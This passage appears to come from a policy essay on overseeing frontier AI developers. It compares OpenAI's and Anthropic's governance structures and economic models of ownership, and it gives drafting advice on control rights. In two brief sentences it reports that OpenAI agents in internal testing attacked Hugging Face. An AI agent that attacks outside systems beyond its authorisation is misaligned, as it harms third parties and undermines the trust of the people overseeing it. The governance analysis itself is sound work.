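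*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorized. In exchange, they get protection from tort lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI models. The private bodies would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care, so they would look more at conduct than at outcomes. The proposal would also regulate companies instead of individual models. Oversight could then cover internal systems and business practices, which matters after the Hugging Face incident.

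Critics of such schemes argue that a developer that can choose its inspector will be tempted to choose a lenient one, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop among rating agencies for the best grade on their securities. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licenses of bad regulators, but with catastrophic risks, the government might not learn that a regulator was too lenient until a catastrophe happened. The government would also have to state the required outcome in measurable terms, a problem that overseers already face. Under Ball's version, a reckless developer can also stay out, while a certified one is protected from some of the lawsuits that might have made it careful. By Shavell's reasoning, the public loses most from this protection when harms are moderate enough that a company could have paid for them.

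An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that payment rules can fix part of the problem with incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes factories that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. An overseer can copy this arrangement in a private contract by choosing the evaluator itself, paying from money set aside at closing, and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests, although the dangers of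 an AI model are harder to recheck than factory emissions.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Under his proposal, regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. Until such a law exists, an overseer that wants a developer to keep a safety promise even after changing its policies has to get that promise in a contract.

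## Choosing and drafting control rights

An overseer needs a control right for safety questions that no test can settle. The rights it can ask for range from a copy of the board papers to the power to dismiss the chief executive. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Control right | What it can stop | What it cannot start | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and observer rights | Nothing directly, though managers may be more careful when an outsider reads the papers | A vote, or any other decision | Staff time and a risk of leaks |
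| A minority seat | A proposal on which the other directors split evenly | Anything most directors oppose | One seat, and perhaps some frankness in the boardroom |
| A veto over listed acts | Acts on the list, such as selling the company | Any act at all | Delay, and possibly concessions, each time it needs a listed act |
| Approval of safety decisions | A release that the overseer considers unsafe | Safety work that no pending decision depends on | Earnings from refused releases, about a fifth of the total in the worked example |
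| Power to appoint a majority of directors | Any decision that reaches the board, if the appointees agree | Anything the appointees won't support | Founders and investors lose the final say |
| Power to dismiss the chief executive | The chief executive's plans | Better decisions by the successor | Good candidates may not want such an insecure job |

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms insist on board seats because their investments are risky. A developer's lawyers are used to such demands, so an overseer with reasonable leverage can probably get access to information, a board seat or a veto over major transactions. They are much less familiar with a right to approve safety decisions, and the developer is likely to want more in return for it.

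A board seat is more useful than observer status, even if the director loses every vote, because directors have better access to information. Under Delaware law, a director may inspect the company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to the role. An observer gets only the access the contract provides, and boards often ask observers to leave during discussions of legal advice.

A veto lets an overseer block actions but not order them. The overseer can still often trade its consent for something it wants, though only when a release is pending. If each month's delay in releasing a model costs the developer $500 million, and the extra tests the overseer wants cost $20 million, the developer will run the tests. If the overseer wants a $2 billion research program instead, the developer does better to hold out, as long as it expects the overseer to give in within four months.

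A company can also get around a veto by doing something the drafters didn't cover. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, gives an example. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission." In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

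Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians of a company's mission can do too much as well as too little, and can be "worse than useless." The directors' authority over the mission did not stop the owner from transferring the disputed business to someone else. An AI developer could similarly avoid an overseer's veto that covers only its own releases by licensing a model to a partner or moving it to an affiliate.

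An overseer can hope to initiate company action only if it appoints directors, and it must then rely on those directors, who owe duties to the company. An overseer that can replace a majority of the directors can also replace the chief executive, by first changing the board and then having the new board make the change. A direct power to replace the chief executive would be faster, but it would still require a successor whom the staff will accept. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most employees threatened to leave.

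A later funding round could end any right that comes with ordinary preferred shares. Fan and Nguyen explain that if a start-up grows more slowly than planned, new investors may make the existing ones convert their preferred shares to common stock and accept a new board. An overseer could lose its seat this way when the developer is short of money and most tempted to cut safety work. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust have some protection because each holds a separate class of stock that gives it power over directors.

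### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI's nonprofit signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on October 27, in return for his agreement not to object to the company's restructuring. Delaware Attorney General Jennings announced similar commitments in a press release the next day, so California's 28 numbered clauses are a better guide to the wording.

Clause 2 gives the nonprofit's board "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give those shares up. The nonprofit can also remove directors, but neither California's text nor the commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice published apply the word "sole" to removal, so other stockholders could have some power of removal too. An overseer should secure sole power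 of removal as well, because a director whom investors can dismiss has to think about what they want.

Under clause 7, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly hurts the holder of Class N stock

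Most of these vetoes protect the power to appoint directors, and protect safety only indirectly. Without them, the company could create a rival class of shares that also elected directors, which would shrink the nonprofit's influence much as Karnofsky's shrank when OpenAI's board grew. The veto on new voting shares has an exception for some new Class B stock, including stock issued in acquisitions. The exception would be unnecessary if Class B holders had no say over directors, so an overseer offered the same wording should ask what say they have.

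Under Clause 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Without this rule, they could lawfully weigh a small risk of serious harm against a billion dollars in revenue. Even with it, a director could vote for a risky release because she believed that humanity would be worse off if a more reckless rival took the lead.

Clause 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which reviews the company's safety decisions, in the nonprofit. It also provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general gets a copy of that contract and of any material amendment. However, the approval right has to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, which outsiders know little about. Delaware's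 press release doesn't mention the contract.

Clause 11, which Delaware's commitments match closely, is the strongest safety term in the document. It lets the SSC require the company to reduce a risk, and halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Passing a test therefore doesn't entitle the company to release a model. The fifth paragraph of the stronger cyberattack clause has the same purpose.

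The SSC's power is less clear before release. Clause 9 covers model development as well as deployment, so the SSC could argue that it may stop a training run. The company could reply that clause 11 allows measures "up to and including" halting a release, which makes halting a release the upper limit. An overseer should settle this in the text, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

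The SSC's chair gets information through clause 10. The chair, a post first held under the agreement by Zico Kolter, must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety. The weakness is that if managers keep a problem from the directors, the chair won't learn of it through clause 10.

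Clause 13 could help with this, although it doesn't mention the SSC. The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees for free, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The company can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The SSC could use this clause to borrow engineers to run its own tests. But those engineers would later return to the managers whose work they had examined, so a committee would be better off with some permanent staff of its own.

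The nonprofit's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter found that the nonprofit had put all but one of its directors on the company's board. Clause 14 requires at least one more director, besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. Delaware's version requires two, counting the chair. Two is few, because if the company's board ignored the SSC, the nonprofit's other directors would have to decide whether to remove themselves from the company's board. Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, which the company's compliance chief provides along with outside lawyers.

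Clause 15 promises that most of the company's directors will be independent of its management. The company's board judges for itself who is independent.

Clauses 18 to 20 give California a continuing role. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't begin until the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware's press release promises advance notice of significant governance changes but doesn't give a number of days.

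These terms protect the structure well but do less for safety decisions. California gets three weeks' notice and paid experts if OpenAI wants to change who appoints its directors, but neither if OpenAI wants to release a dangerous model. For a material change to the SSC's authority, clause 11 requires advance notice but no minimum notice period or payment for experts.

Clause 27 requires written consent from both sides to end the memorandum, so a later management can't drop it alone, the way a developer can drop its own safety policy.

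### The missing definition of safety

The duty in clause 8 and the approval right in clause 9 both apply to "safety and security," which the memorandum never defines. It quotes one phrase from a 2024 board resolution about the SSC, on safety processes in model development and deployment, but this doesn't settle the limits of the term.

Some decisions OpenAI might make could be safety decisions, commercial ones or both. Examples include moving a tenth of its safety team's computing power to a product launch, signing a customer who wants a model with fewer safeguards, and rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Clause 12 contains a separate promise of measures to reduce risks to teenagers. This might mean that those risks are part of "safety", or that they needed their own clause because they aren't.

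The memorandum doesn't name anyone to decide borderline cases. Managers will usually decide them first because they choose what to send to the committee. Classification can matter as much as the veto, because a company that calls a decision commercial avoids the approval right and also brings stockholders' profits back into the directors' deliberations.

A long closed list of safety decisions would be a poor solution, since it would have the same problem as the list of coal impurities. OpenAI's vague wording at least allows the SSC to claim jurisdiction over a danger that nobody had thought of in 2025. An overseer can keep this advantage and still reduce the uncertainty:

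> (1) A Safety Matter is any decision that could materially change the likelihood or severity of serious harm from the Developer's AI systems, during training, internal use or release. (2) Safety Matters include a release, a change to the safety policy, a cut in the safety teams' staff or computing power, and a contract that loosens a model's safeguards. (3) The Developer will describe each Safety Matter to the Committee at least 14 days before deciding it. (4) If the Committee in good faith considers something a Safety Matter, the Developer will treat it as one until the Panel rules otherwise.

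The first paragraph covers decisions that nobody foresaw, and the second prevents disputes over foreseeable ones. The fourth stops managers from deciding what counts as a safety matter. A developer will object that the committee could then call anything a safety matter, including prices. The panel gives the developer some protection, although the developer would lose time while the panel deliberated. If the developer still refuses, the overseer could offer to exempt a few subjects by name.

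### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Its common stock has five classes, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before such a sale. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors.

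| Class | Holder | Votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds one share | Election and removal of four of seven directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders, which holds one share | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
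| A | Public investors and other stockholders | General stockholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust gained its power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain key board actions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

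Four of seven is the smallest possible majority. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the other three seats belong to Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela, and one more director elected by the founders and Class A stockholders. If one trust-elected director sides with those three, the trust's other appointees lose the vote.

The trust is also further from day-to-day decisions than OpenAI's SSC. NDTV Profit points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to persuade its four directors or replace them, and if the other three directors opposed the dismissal, all four would have to vote for it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees don't set strategy either. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving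 advice, so a trustee who thinks a model is dangerous can't simply halt its release. The registration statement also doesn't describe a rule like OpenAI's mission-only rule for directors.

Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk. Its members, according to KSL, are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust put Narasimhan on the board in April 2026. Because the committee is part of the company's own board, it doesn't give the trust a separate way to block the company, whereas the SSC gives OpenAI's nonprofit one. The trust's control of the board also means that Nasdaq's rules don't require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. This probably matters less for the four seats that the trust fills itself.

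The founders control nearly everything else that stockholders vote on. Their 50.1% doesn't shrink when Anthropic sells more Class A stock. A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how to cast its votes, so any four of the seven can control the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares, or giving the company "cause" for removal.

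Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes how the founders' power ends. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust keeps its appointment rights, and Class A holders take over the founders' share of the vote.

At that point the board also becomes staggered, according to KSL, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. A staggered board makes a hostile takeover harder, but it can also slow an overseer. If the trust could act only at elections and its four seats were spread over the three groups, it would need three annual elections to replace them all. Delaware's default rule lets stockholders remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. An overseer should therefore make sure the charter lets it remove its own appointees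 at any time, for any reason.

### Who can end Anthropic's trust

Fried and Reiter approve of the stockholders' supermajority power over the trust as it stood before the public offering, and call it a kill switch. They argue that OpenAI's guardians nearly wiped out its investors in 2023, and that Anthropic's trustees will be more careful because investors can remove them.

The earlier charter was more protective than this suggests, at least in one respect. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online analysis, found that a charter amendment affecting the trust needed approval from at least 75% of the board as well as the stockholder vote. Once the trust had elected its three directors, they could have blocked an amendment, because 75% of a five-member board meant four directors. But the analysis noted that this protection did not necessarily extend to the trust agreement, a separate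 document. An overseer with a strong amendment clause in the charter can still lose its power if a separate agreement like this one is easier to change.

A power to overrule the trust seems to remain after the offering, but different people can now use it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Employees probably take part through their Class E stock, which gives them votes on what Popular AI calls specified protections. Class T has its own conditions for amendment, and news reports on the offering don't give the new threshold.

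If the decision depends on general stockholder votes, no supermajority is possible without Founder LLC, whatever the threshold, because everyone else together has only 49.9%. The seven founders also own Class A stock, which comes to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Tech Portal's valuation implies about 13 billion shares of all kinds. That brings the founders' total, including Founder LLC's votes, to roughly 56% of the general vote, and probably higher, because some of the 13 billion shares have no vote. If the threshold were two-thirds, they would need at most another 10 percentage points or so, and employees who own Class A stock might supply much of that.

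This changes the purpose of the kill switch. Fried and Reiter valued it as a protection for investors, but people who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange now can't use it on their own. The founders can help to use it, and they include the chief executive and the president, who are among the people the trust is supposed to oversee. That weakens the trust's power over them, although an investor who wants profit might be an even worse person to hold the switch, and the founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity.

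Anthropic has also planned for Class T stock disappearing or passing to someone who doesn't share its mission. KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, and that the company wants to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change." But the trust would no longer choose directors. Unless the charter provides another method, stockholders would presumably fill the empty seats in a general vote, which the founders control for now.

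### The two structures side by side

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the main control right | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The LTBT |
| Directors | Appoints all of them | Elects and removes four of seven |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Through the directors it appoints | Through its four directors, who must all agree if the other three object |
| Halting a release | The SSC can do it directly | The trust can't, but the board can |
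| Directors' duty on safety | Only the mission counts | They balance stockholders, public benefit and the people affected |
| Other major votes | The company needs the Foundation's approval for listed acts | The founders have 50.1% |
| Information | The SSC's chair can attend all company board and committee meetings | Trustees get advance notice of certain key actions, under the 2023 terms |
| Notice to a public authority | 21 days for listed changes | None in the share structure |
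| How the right could end | The Foundation gives up its Class N stock | The founders and employees overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |

OpenAI's written terms are stronger in nearly every row. Their main weakness is that most of the people who hold the Foundation's powers also run the company's board. Anthropic's trustees seem more separate from the company but have weaker powers. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good-governance body, not an AI safety body.

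Fried and Reiter expect future companies to copy Anthropic, because investors should be wary of guardians they can't dismiss. Their evidence against fully insulated guardians comes from only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Stock market investors also seem less worried than Fried and Reiter are. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above a range of $70 to $78, although the buyers got almost no control. The price might have been higher with ordinary voting rights, but a developer this popular with investors can't easily argue that outside control would prevent it from raising money.

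### Requiring a safety committee by law

An overseer without leverage can't get any of these rights by bargaining. Fan and Nguyen studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concluded that their unusual structures were full of conflicts. They propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI start-ups. Such a law would also cover start-ups whose founders have no interest in outside oversight, and no developer could gain an advantage over rivals by refusing a committee.

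The difficulty is who would sit on the committee. Fan and Nguyen themselves explain that the board of a venture-backed start-up answers to its stockholders, and that investment firms often hold most of the votes. A committee drawn from that board would have the same loyalties unless the law also changed how its members were chosen or what they had to consider. Legally requiring a committee also wouldn't by itself give anyone a veto.

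US accounting law offers a more detailed model. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed on a stock exchange have needed an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires the outside auditor, can hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and must give employees a confidential way to raise concerns. A safety committee could have equivalent powers over outside evaluators and safety staff. An overseer with some leverage can write these powers into its agreement without waiting for a law, and can ask for its appointee to chair the committee.

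### A drafting checklist

1. Scope: cover training and internal use as well as release, and let the overseer or an agreed panel decide whether a borderline matter is a safety matter.
2. Scope: cover the ways around the right, including licensing a model to a partner, moving it to an affiliate and selling the part of the business that owns it.
3. Scope: provide for silence. If the overseer hasn't answered by the deadline, a release should wait, but routine matters can go ahead so that the developer isn't stuck because someone is on vacation.
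4. Information: give the overseer everything the board receives, and also raw test results, incident reports and private conversations with safety staff, so that managers can't filter what it learns.
5. Information: write confidentiality terms that still let the overseer consult outside experts and warn a public authority about serious danger.
6. Staff: set a budget before closing for technical staff and a lawyer who work only for the overseer. If the developer lends engineers, bar it from punishing them for what they find.
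7. Removal: give the overseer the sole right to remove and replace its appointees, at any time and without cause, and state how quickly it must fill a vacancy.
8. Removal: limit how many of the people who exercise the right may also be directors, employees or major stockholders of the developer.
9. Amendment: require the overseer's consent to changes in every document on which the right depends, including the charter, the bylaws, any trust agreement and any service contract, and to a merger that would have the same effect.
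10. Amendment: exclude the developer's managers and founders from any vote to end the right, and give a public authority at least 21 days' notice with all the material facts.
11. Amendment: state that the right survives a new funding round, a conversion of shares and a public offering, and that the holder can't sell it or give it up for payment.

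## Deciding who should own and control the developer

How much an overseer needs any of these rights depends on who owns the developer, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The overseer has to be able to step in if the owner profits from skipping safety work that nobody can measure, but can otherwise use its leverage for something else. Three economic models compare owners in this way, but they deal with prisons, schools and charities, so some of their assumptions need changing for AI.

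### Private ownership and the rush to release

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a private company. In their model, the contract describes a basic service but can't cover everything that affects quality. The manager can make changes that cut costs but lower quality, such as hiring cheaper guards, or changes that improve quality. The contract neither requires nor forbids these changes. Both sides can see them, but no court can verify them.

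Every change needs the owner's approval. A private owner can therefore cut costs without asking anyone, but has to negotiate with the government to get paid for better quality. A public manager needs the government's approval to cut costs or improve quality. Whenever the two sides negotiate, they split the gain equally.

For an AI developer, cutting costs translates fairly naturally into releasing sooner with less testing. Let e be the effort that goes into speed, c(e) what the developer gains from it, and b(e) the safety lost. Let i be the effort that goes into improving safety, and β(i) the resulting benefit. Each unit of effort costs 1, and a prime marks the effect of one more unit. The manager then chooses the effort that satisfies these conditions:

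| | Effort on speed | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½ × β′(i) = 1 |
| Public owner | (λ/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1 |

λ is the share of the value of a public manager's ideas that the government would lose by replacing him. The private owner ignores b, the lost safety, so he rushes. He also does too little to improve safety because he gets only half the benefit. The public manager takes lost safety into account because he has to persuade a government that cares about it, but he has a weak incentive to do either kind of work.

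The invented functions c(e) = 20√e, b(e) = e and β(i) = 20√i illustrate how large these effects can be. The effort columns show the milder case, and speed is three times as damaging in the last column.

| | Effort on speed | Effort on safety | Net value, b(e) = e | Net value, b(e) = 3e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 25 | 100 | 150 | 125 |
| Private owner | 100 | 25 | 75 | −125 |
| Public owner, λ = 1 | 11 | 25 | 119 | 99 |
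| Public owner, λ = ½ | 4 | 6 | 76 | 64 |

In the milder case, private ownership does about as well as public ownership with a manager who is fairly easy to replace. When speed is more damaging, the private owner rushes just as much, and the company does more harm than good. Hart and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the damage from cutting costs never exceeds the savings. That assumption is reasonable for many public services, but an overseer worried about catastrophes can't make it.

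Two other assumptions probably make private ownership look too good for AI. The private owner gets half of the safety benefit because a government buys the service and will pay for improvements. Nobody buys safety from an AI developer on behalf of everyone its models might hurt, so the developer's share may be much less than half. Competition also helps less in AI. Hart and colleagues show that private suppliers behave ideally if they compete for customers who can judge quality, because a supplier that lowers quality has to charge less. An AI developer's customers can judge whether a model writes good code, but they have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, and they may well switch to whichever developer releases first.

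The case for public ownership assumes that the government wants what society wants. Hart and colleagues also consider politicians with other aims. A corrupt politician privatizes too much because he can sell a company cheaply in return for a bribe, while one who wants public employees' votes privatizes too little. With an AI developer, the government might also want military advantage and push for speed as hard as any investor would.

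An overseer can also choose a mix of public and private control. In *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo respond to the prison model by studying prisons that a private company runs under state-appointed supervisors. An AI company whose releases need a public official's approval would be similar.

### Whether the party that cares most should own the project

Safety is a public good in the economic sense, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped produce it. *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2001) concludes that the party that values a public good most should own the project that produces it, even if the other party does all the work.

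In one example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2 and values the improvement at 1. An educational charity values the improvement at 5 but doesn't know how to make it. The improvement is worth making, but the two sides can't write a contract for it and have to bargain after the government has spent the money.

If the government owns the school, it will use the improvement whatever the charity does. The charity then gets its 5 without paying, so the government would lose 1 by investing and doesn't invest. If the charity owns the school, it needs the government's help to complete the improvement, and neither side gets anything unless they agree. They split the total value of 6, so the government receives 3, spends 2 and gains 1.

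Let θ₁ and θ₂ be how much the investing party and the other party value each unit of the public good. Let T be the amount they produce together, and A the amount the owner produces alone if they fall out. Before subtracting its costs, the investing party gets

½ × [(θ₁ + θ₂) × T − (θ₂ − θ₁) × A].

When the other party cares more, a higher A leaves the investing party with less. In the example, A is 1 if the government owns the school and 0 if the charity does, so the government gets 1 if it owns the school and 3 if the charity does.

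On this reasoning, a foundation that cares deeply about AI safety should own the developer even though the developer's engineers do all the work. But the owner must be able to stick to a refusal. If the charity and the government disagreed, the charity would do better to hand the school back and get 5 for free than to insist on a deal worth 3. A government that expected this wouldn't invest. Besley and Ghatak therefore assume that ownership is hard to transfer later. A foundation that everyone expects to give in during a crisis lacks this advantage.

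Besley and Ghatak describe several exceptions, and some of them seem to fit AI better than the main result:

- The project may also produce private gains, such as profits. If these are important enough, the party doing the work should own it.
- One party may care only about money. It should still be the owner if its work is important enough.
- The parties may disagree about what a good project looks like, as a religious charity and a secular government might about a school. The party that cares most may then be the wrong owner, because the other side loses interest in a project designed to suit someone else.
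- Joint ownership, under which nothing goes ahead without both parties' agreement, can be best when the party that cares less does the more important work.

The last exception supports giving an overseer a veto rather than ownership of the whole company. In the school example, joint ownership would also give the government 3. An AI developer's engineers strongly affect the result, and they would have more reason to invest in safety if the overseer had to reach an agreement with them.

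Economists disagree about how far to trust the main result. *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered* finds that it holds under a different rule for dividing the gains. Schmitz, in a paper also titled *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, finds that if bargaining doesn't go smoothly, the best owner depends on the technology as well as on who cares more. *Optimal ownership of public goods in the presence of transaction costs* (Müller and Schmitz, 2017) shows that if starting negotiations is costly, the government can be the better owner even when the charity cares more and does the investing. In a laboratory experiment with 480 participants, Kusterer and Schmitz found support for the older theory of private ownership but some reason to doubt Besley and Ghatak's version. So an overseer can't justify control simply by caring more about safety than the developer does.

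### Taking away the profit motive

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked why anyone would start a company whose profits they can't take home. In their model, customers pay before the founder chooses the level of quality, which no court can verify. A nonprofit founder gains less from lowering quality than the founder of an ordinary company, because he can't keep the savings as cash. He can spend them only on perquisites, such as nicer offices and longer vacations, which are worth less to him.

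Let d, a number below 1, be the value to the founder of a dollar's worth of perquisites. Let s be what he loses for each unit by which he lowers quality, whether through guilt or a worse reputation, and k′(q) the cost of one more unit of quality. The ordinary founder chooses the quality at which k′(q) = s, and the nonprofit founder the quality at which

d × k′(q) = s.

Suppose s is 4 and k′(q) equals q. The ordinary company then provides a quality of 4, and a nonprofit with d = ½ provides 8. If d is 0.9, the nonprofit provides only about 4.4. The founder doesn't have to be selfless for this to work, but he must get much less out of the company's money than an ordinary owner would.

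Nonprofit status reassures customers only if the founder can't convert the company later and collect the profits. In 2001, Glaeser and Shleifer considered American law fairly good at preventing this. But they also predicted that very profitable businesses would rarely be nonprofits, because a nonprofit's founder can benefit from profits only through perks such as nicer offices, which have limited value. OpenAI's history fits this prediction quite well. It was a nonprofit when it had little to sell, created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns in 2019, and switched to ordinary stock in 2025, when it was worth about $500 billion.

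The model also helps explain why the 2017 grant to OpenAI achieved so little. A general donation improves quality at a nonprofit because the founder then values each additional dollar of perquisites less. It has no effect at an ordinary company, and less effect at a nonprofit that already has plenty of other income.

Removing the owners' profits can also let another group take control. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, found signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and churches. He thought these organizations still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. AI laboratories also have elite workers, but competition gives those workers little reason to protect outsiders.

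### The OpenAI Foundation's two kinds of stock

As Glaeser and Shleifer's model requires, the OpenAI Foundation can't pay out profits to its directors. But the company it controls can pay its investors and employees, and the Foundation held 26% of that company after the 2025 restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) put the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million.

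OpenAI presents this as an advantage. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy. This complicates the theory. Although the Foundation's directors can't keep the money, people who have chosen to run a charity may value a dollar for medical research as much as a dollar of their own, so d in the model could be close to 1.

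The amounts are large enough to influence a conscientious director. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking private funding at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. If the Foundation still owns about 26%, a delay that lowers the company's value by 1% costs the Foundation roughly $3.6 billion, almost 90 times the $41 million or so it awarded in grants in 2025. A director who votes to hold back a model may therefore be giving up that much money to avoid a harm that might never have happened.

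A partial stake is still better than full ownership. In the earlier example with invented numbers, releasing a dangerous model earns an extra 60 and causes the public a loss of 200. An owner who gets the whole 60 will release it if he gives each unit of public loss less than 30% of the weight he gives each unit of his own gain. An owner with a 26% stake gets only 15.6, so he will release it only if that weight is below 7.8%. Someone with no stake has no financial reason to release it.

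Two complaints about the restructuring therefore conflict. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. He may have been right under charity law, but a 51% stake would raise the threshold in the example from 7.8% to about 15%.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The long period discourages the Foundation from seeking a quick profit. But this warrant pays nothing whether the share price rises ninefold or collapses, so its holder may prefer a risky strategy to a steady one. An overseer negotiating a charity's compensation should ask for ordinary shares or cash instead.

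Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the OpenAI Foundation controls the board through its Class N stock and could sell its whole equity stake without losing that control. They belong to a coalition critical of the restructuring, and they raise this as a risk that investors should know about. For safety, a sale might be the best thing the Foundation could do, because it would still choose the directors but would no longer lose billions by delaying a model.

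If the Foundation sold its stake, it would miss any later rise in the price, and with no financial interest left, it might become careless about damaging a useful business. It also couldn't sell quickly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of its wealth exists only on paper. An overseer could ask for a fixed schedule, such as selling a tenth of the stake every year whatever the price, so that the directors can't time a sale around a release. The early proceeds could pay for the Foundation's own safety staff.

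### Profit caps and the need for capital

OpenAI's earlier structure capped what investors and employees could earn and gave the nonprofit the rest. An investor who has reached the cap earns nothing more from another risky release. Weiss doubts that the cap works, largely because the biggest investors in AI often want something other than a financial return. In 2023, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups worldwide. In a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units, only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones, such as early access to technology or new demand for the parent company's products. A cloud company that wants a new model for its customers can still push for an early release after it has reached the cap.

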